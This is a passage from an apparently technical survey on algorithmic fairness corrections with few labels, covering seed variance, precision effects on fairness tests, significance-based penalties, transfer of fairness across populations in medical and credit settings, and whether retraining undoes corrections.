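Two corrections can use the same people and the same settings and still leave different gaps. Savani and colleagues' ten networks, which differed only in their random seed, had different gaps even before any correction. Ganesh, Strobel and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced such variation mainly to the order in which the network sees its training data. Predictions for under-represented groups change the most during training, so the examples that come last strongly influence the final gap. Ganesh and colleagues could control accuracy on particular groups by changing the data order in a single pass over the training set, with a negligible effect on overall performance.

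If reordering the examples in one pass over the data can change the gap, an improvement after a short fine-tuning run may come from the order of the examples and not from the fairness penalty. As with balanced data, the control is to run the same steps several times without the penalty and compare the results.

The margins of error in the first table do not include this variation between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared six adaptations of a speech model that differed only in their seed. For Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, the spread of results across the six runs was 2.7 times as wide as the interval calculated from a single run. A developer checking whether one finished model is fair can ignore the other seeds, because that model has one true gap. Anyone testing whether a method works must account for both sampling error and variation between seeds,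 but most of the small experiments with few labels average over only three runs.

The way a computer does its calculations can also change the result of a fairness test when that result is close. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, the people and the decision threshold fixed and changed only how the hardware and software did the calculations. Small changes in precision altered some individual decisions but almost never the outcome of a fairness test. Coarser number formats, which companies use to run models cheaply, had larger effects. On a parity test with a tolerance of 0.05, one 24-billion-parameter language model passed in such a format, with a gap of 0.042, but failed at full precision, with a gap of 0.057.

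Every pass-or-fail verdict that changed had a sampling interval that included the pass mark. For the smaller models in the study, 6 of the 17 verdicts with such an interval changed, and none of the other 43 did. Those tests used thousands of people or more. With fifty people, the interval is wide enough to include almost any pass mark a regulator might choose.

### Declining to correct

If a sample is too small to distinguish a real gap from noise, a method could leave the gap uncorrected. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) does this by basing its fairness penalty on the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. A measured gap of 0.20 has an excess of 0.05 if its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.35, and an excess of zero if the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.55.

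The training method, SAFER, applies roughly the same rule through a smooth penalty on

|gap| − 1.96 × SE

When this is well below zero, the penalty has almost no gradient, so training proceeds nearly as usual. A small extra term keeps pushing all gaps down slightly, because otherwise the correction stops once a gap falls to the threshold.

The clearest test used German credit records, with 500 people for training and 32 overlapping subgroups that had about 11 positives each. Hardly any of the gaps were statistically significant, so many of them may not have been real. With SAFER, the prediction loss stayed near 0.53 even under a strong penalty. Without the significance threshold, the same penalty raised the loss to 0.69, so the classifier did no better than one that gives everybody a probability of one half.

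SAFER trains a new model and needs everyone's group label, so it does not itself correct an existing model with a few labels, but its threshold could be used in a fine-tuning penalty. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small subgroup can remain below the threshold, in which case SAFER applies no pressure to reduce it.

Seldonian algorithms use one part of the data to find a candidate model and another to test whether it meets the user's fairness requirement with high confidence. If the candidate fails, the algorithm reports that it found no solution instead of returning a model.

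With fifty people, the algorithm would rarely return anything else. Suppose it must show with 95% confidence that the parity gap is at most 0.10, and it keeps 25 of the fifty for the test, split evenly between men and women. With acceptance rates near one half, the margin of error is 0.39, so a candidate would fail even if its measured gap were zero. To pass, a candidate with a measured gap of zero would need about 190 test people in each group, and one with a measured gap of 0.05 would need about 770.

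Returning nothing may be right for a new product. But a few-shot correction starts from a model already in use, so declining to correct it means keeping the base model. The hair-colour network would then continue to misclassify nearly three quarters of blond men, a failure large enough to detect with a handful of labelled photographs.

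## Whether the correction survives a new population or further training

The margins of error in the previous section assume that the labelled people are a random sample of those the model will classify, but often they aren't. An adaptation set may contain only people who answered an optional survey, and a model corrected in one hospital may be used in another. Its owner may also retrain it on new data.

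### Three ways a population can differ

Suppose a bank's corrected model accepts only applicants who have held their job for at least two years. In the adaptation set, 60% of men and 60% of women have held their job that long. In both groups, 80% of these people would repay, compared with 40% of the others. Both groups therefore have an acceptance rate of 0.60 and a true positive rate of 0.48/(0.48 + 0.16) = 0.75, so demographic parity and equal opportunity hold exactly.

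The bank then uses the model in a second city. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| What differs in the second city | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Features: only 40% of women have held their job for two years | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Group shares: women are half of the applicants instead of a third | 0 | 0 |
| Labels: 80% of women with newer jobs would repay, not 40% | 0 | 0.15 |

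If only the group shares change, both gaps stay at zero because each rate is calculated within one group. If women with newer jobs become better risks, the model accepts as many women as before, but more of the women it refuses would have repaid.

*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions that guarantee a fairness gap carries over to a new population. For demographic parity, the model's inputs must have the same distribution within each group in both populations. For equalized odds, the distribution must match within each combination of group and true class.

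These conditions also matter for group-balanced adaptation sets, which differ from the population by design. Balancing changes the proportion of blond men in the set without changing what blond men look like. An equalized odds gap measured on a balanced set therefore holds for the population, apart from sampling error, but a parity gap does not. For example, the perfect hair-colour classifier from the section on last-layer retraining has an 18-point parity gap on CelebA's test set but would have none on a balanced set.

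### Fairness Warnings

A developer may know only the averages of a new population, such as its mean age. Slack and colleagues designed Fairness Warnings, the points score mentioned in the first section, for this situation. They made 2,000 shifted copies of a test set. For each copy, they drew a random shift for every numerical feature, typically about as large as the feature's standard deviation, and added it to everyone's value. For each yes-or-no feature, they drew a new share of "yes" and refilled the column at random. The points score uses whole-number weights to predict from these shifts whether the model will fail a fairness threshold.

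For the parity network on COMPAS, the rule adds 20 points for each extra prior offence in the new population's average and subtracts 2 points for each extra year of average age. A score below −1 triggers a warning. If defendants are one year older on average and nothing else changes, the score is −2, which triggers the warning. The rule is probably this sensitive because the network barely passed, with a parity ratio of 81% against a threshold of 80%.

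The rule classified 88% of the held-out copies correctly. Slack and colleagues also applied the method to models that Fair-MAML had adapted to a new state using 10 labelled communities. The table compares the rules with always giving the more common answer, and with a random forest, a more complex model that is harder to interpret.

| Model and measure | Scoring rule | Most common answer | Random forest |
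|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, parity | 88% | 60% | 94% |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 86% | 73% | 89% |
| Crime rates, parity | 71% | 52% | 88% |
| Crime rates, equal opportunity | 68% | 62% | 77% |

For the models adapted from few samples, the warnings were much less reliable, and the equal opportunity rule was only slightly better than always giving the same answer.

Even the 88% applies only to simulated changes. The simulation adds the same amount to everyone's value, which moves both groups together, so no copy reproduces the change that opened the bank's parity gap, in which only women's job histories differed. The simulation also leaves everyone's true class unchanged. If the test set is small, all 2,000 results depend on the same few people.

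A model that triggers no warning is therefore not guaranteed to be fair. Slack and colleagues advise using the scores only to reject models.

### From one hospital to another

Schrouff and colleagues measured how a real change of population affected fairness in a medical classifier. They trained a network to recognise skin conditions using 12,024 cases from two American states. On new cases from the same source, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the largest difference was 12.86 points.

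To find out why, they compared the patients' ages and sexes, then the diagnoses of patients of the same age and sex, and finally the images of patients who also had the same diagnosis. They found differences at every step. The Colombian patients were older and had a different mix of diagnoses, and their images differed even after this matching, so neither condition for a gap to carry over was met.

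Their second experiment corrected a model that used records from general units to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. Post-processing for equalized odds across age groups removed almost all of the equalized odds gap in those units and cut the difference in accuracy from 7 points to 0.8. In the same hospital's cardiac units, the correction widened the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and increased the difference in accuracy from about 7 points to 11.4.

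This may be because the uncorrected model underserved patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units but favoured them in the cardiac units. A correction that helped them in the general units would then have added to their advantage in the cardiac units. A shortage of labels is an unlikely cause, since the general units supplied 17,641 patients.

Corrections sometimes transfer to a new population. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Networks that performed better in Boston also performed better elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. Across 16 combinations of diagnostic task and sensitive attribute, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative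 in five and only weakly positive in three. The highest correlation was 0.98, for fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways to choose a network using only the Boston data. Choosing networks whose features revealed the least about patients' age, race or sex led to smaller gaps at other sites, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston. This suggests that last-layer retraining might transfer poorly, because it leaves all the demographic information in the features.

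*SWiFT* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against that. They trained a network to detect melanoma, fine-tuned it on about 3,600 images balanced by skin tone, and tested it on two other collections. Their method, also called SWiFT, estimates how much each weight affects the fairness gap and prediction, then makes the largest updates to weights that mainly affect the gap. It then resets part of the last layer and refits the whole layer. The table gives the equalized odds gap.

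| Correction | Fitzpatrick-17k | DDI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.159 | 0.113 |
| Whole network, balanced data | 0.160 | 0.141 |
| Whole network, balanced data and penalty | 0.123 | 0.128 |
| Last layer only | 0.113 | 0.088 |
| SWiFT | 0.096 | 0.064 |

Fine-tuning the last layer narrowed the average gap on both collections, while fine-tuning the whole network did not help on DDI. But DDI has only 656 images, and the results varied so much between runs that the methods' ranges overlap. The networks also classified images in both collections poorly, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5.

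A correction may transfer better if it addresses the cause of the gap. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) concerns models that outline the heart on MRI scans. Showing the model more scans from the underrepresented ethnic group narrowed the gap on data from the original source but not on external data. Earlier work had found that scans from different ethnic groups differed mainly outside the heart. On the external data, an approach that cropped the scans performed better for both groups than a model using uncropped scans.

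All these tests used existing records. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies in one field of medical imaging. Only 11 compared accuracy across groups of mothers, and none tested a bias correction prospectively, on patients who arrived after it was designed.

### Keeping the classifier and changing its inputs

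If a correction does not transfer, the developer can make a new one for each population. Huang, Tang and Chang (2024), in *AdapFair*, do this without changing the classifier. They put a second model in front of it that alters each person's features, and train this model to minimise

λ × prediction loss + (1 − λ) × distance between the groups' scores

The distance is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's. In an earlier example, one group had scores of 0.55 and 0.55 and the other had 0.95 and 0.15. Both groups average 0.55, so a penalty on the difference in means is zero, but the Wasserstein distance, using squared differences, is 0.16. If the Wasserstein distance is zero, the groups have equal acceptance rates at every threshold.

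The transformation is invertible, so it cannot make two different people's data identical. One version uses a separate transformation for each group and needs the sensitive attribute at decision time, while another uses the same transformation for everyone. The developer does not need access to the classifier's weights, but the classifier must return gradients with respect to its inputs, which few commercial services would provide.

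Huang and colleagues trained an income classifier on people from Michigan and applied it to people from Alabama, with sex as the sensitive attribute. AdapFair kept the parity and equal opportunity gaps small with little loss of accuracy, and did better than the rival methods. But the comparison favours AdapFair, because the researchers fitted its transformation to the new population and did not refit three of the rival methods.

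AdapFair can also switch to a different fairness measure. A classifier trained for equalized odds on the crime data had a parity gap of about 0.3, which a new transformation reduced. On skin images, AdapFair cut the parity gap between skin tones from 0.171 to 0.047 with almost no loss of accuracy. It cut the gap between age groups from 0.310 to 0.035, but accuracy fell from 0.749 to 0.660.

The experiments do not show that AdapFair works with few labels. Its transformation is a neural network with many weights, trained on data from people whose class and sensitive attribute are both known. It could overfit a sample of fifty people as easily as a fine-tuned classifier could.

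### Whether further training undoes the correction

Many owners retrain their models as new data arrive, usually for accuracy alone. This can reverse a correction, as the invented four-person example from the section on fine-tuning shows. There, one step on the fairness penalty reduced the proxy's weight from 1 to 0.46. Suppose the owner then trains on two new people, (1, 1) in the positive class and (−1, −1) in the negative class, for whom the proxy agrees with the core feature. One cross-entropy step of the same size raises the proxy's weight to 0.75, which undoes more than half of the reduction.

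The gap itself returns more slowly here because the core feature's weight rises by the same amount as the proxy's. Among the original four people, the gap grows only from 0.08 to 0.10, and it stays below 0.14 however long this training continues, though such a limit isn't guaranteed in a real network.

The outcome is easier to predict for last-layer retraining. The result of a refit run to completion does not depend on the starting weights, so a later refit on ordinary data replaces the correction. In the CelebA experiments by LaBonte and colleagues, this would lower worst-group accuracy from 87.0% back to about 41.9%.

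For whole networks, Zhang and Zhou found that ordinary fine-tuning could bring back unequal treatment in a network trained for parity. *GRADIEND* (2025) changed language models' weights to reduce social bias, then fine-tuned the models to work out what pronouns refer to. GPT-2 lost the improvement, while DistilBERT kept it. In most of the other models, fine-tuning alone reduced the measured bias. Making the correction after fine-tuning avoided the problem but sometimes slightly reduced performance on the task. These tests measured stereotypes in language models, not gaps between groups in a classifier's decisions.

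Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied the reverse case, in which a biased model is fine-tuned on better data. They trained one network to recognise gender and others to recognise attributes such as hats, then fine-tuned each on 1,024 CelebA images for a new task. The gender network ended up no more biased than the other networks on 7 of 11 tasks, but its bias carried over on the remaining four. The difference disappeared with enough fine-tuning images, about 512 for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

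They then deliberately varied the share of women among the people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning images. When women made up 20%, the fine-tuned network's false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.46. Raising the share to 30% reduced the gap to 0.27 with no loss in AUC, and raising it to 40% reduced the gap to 0.05 but lowered AUC from 0.88 to 0.85. Sets of only 128 images needed larger changes in composition to narrow the gap.

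If about a thousand well-chosen images can override a bias, small adaptation sets are promising, but further training on a thousand ordinary images might also undo the correction. A correction should therefore be more likely to survive a short update than a long one.

None of these studies tests this directly with few labels. A direct test would be to correct a finished classifier using sensitive-attribute labels for a few dozen people, train it further on ordinary data, and measure the gap again on new people. Until someone does this, a developer should assume that any update may have undone the correction, and should repeat the correction as the last step of each update. That requires keeping the adaptation set or collecting a new one, which is difficult for race in the European Union because Article 4a requires the data to be deleted.

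### What to monitor when few new labels arrive

Yang and colleagues call for continuous monitoring of overall and per-group performance in clinics. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to test clinical AI models on data from other sites. Schrouff and colleagues suggest running a model at a new site without letting it affect care, retraining it on local data if necessary, and monitoring its fairness after release.

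A developer can do some monitoring without sensitive labels, by comparing the averages of the features, the distribution of scores and the overall acceptance rate with their values at the time of the correction. In the bank's second city, the change in women's job histories would lower the overall acceptance rate from 60% to 53% if women were a third of applicants. With 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so the bank would notice the drop. It would not know which group had changed, though, and a rise in men's acceptance rate could hide the fall in women's.

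Measuring the gap itself requires new labels, and collecting a few each month is a slow way to find a problem. If the bank learns the sex of 12 men and 12 women each month, the 95% margin of error on one month's parity gap is about 0.40. After a year it is about 0.11, small enough to detect the gap of 0.20 but too late for most of that year's applicants. The bank could instead collect labels when a change is likely, such as after a model update, when a new branch opens or when the overall figures shift. After an update, the bank can make the best use of a few labels by running the old and new models on the same people, as in the paired comparison from the previous section.

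The developer should record each group's error rate as well as the gap between groups. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, a network trained on X-rays from Stanford wrongly called ill patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. The gap alone would not have shown that the network had become worse for both. Where possible, the new labels should also cover attributes that the correction ignored, since it may have harmed groups defined by those attributes.

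Sensitive labels do not reveal every change. If women with newer jobs become better risks, the bank cannot discover this from its own records, because it refuses all such applicants and never learns who would have repaid. It would have to accept a few at random and wait to see whether they repay.
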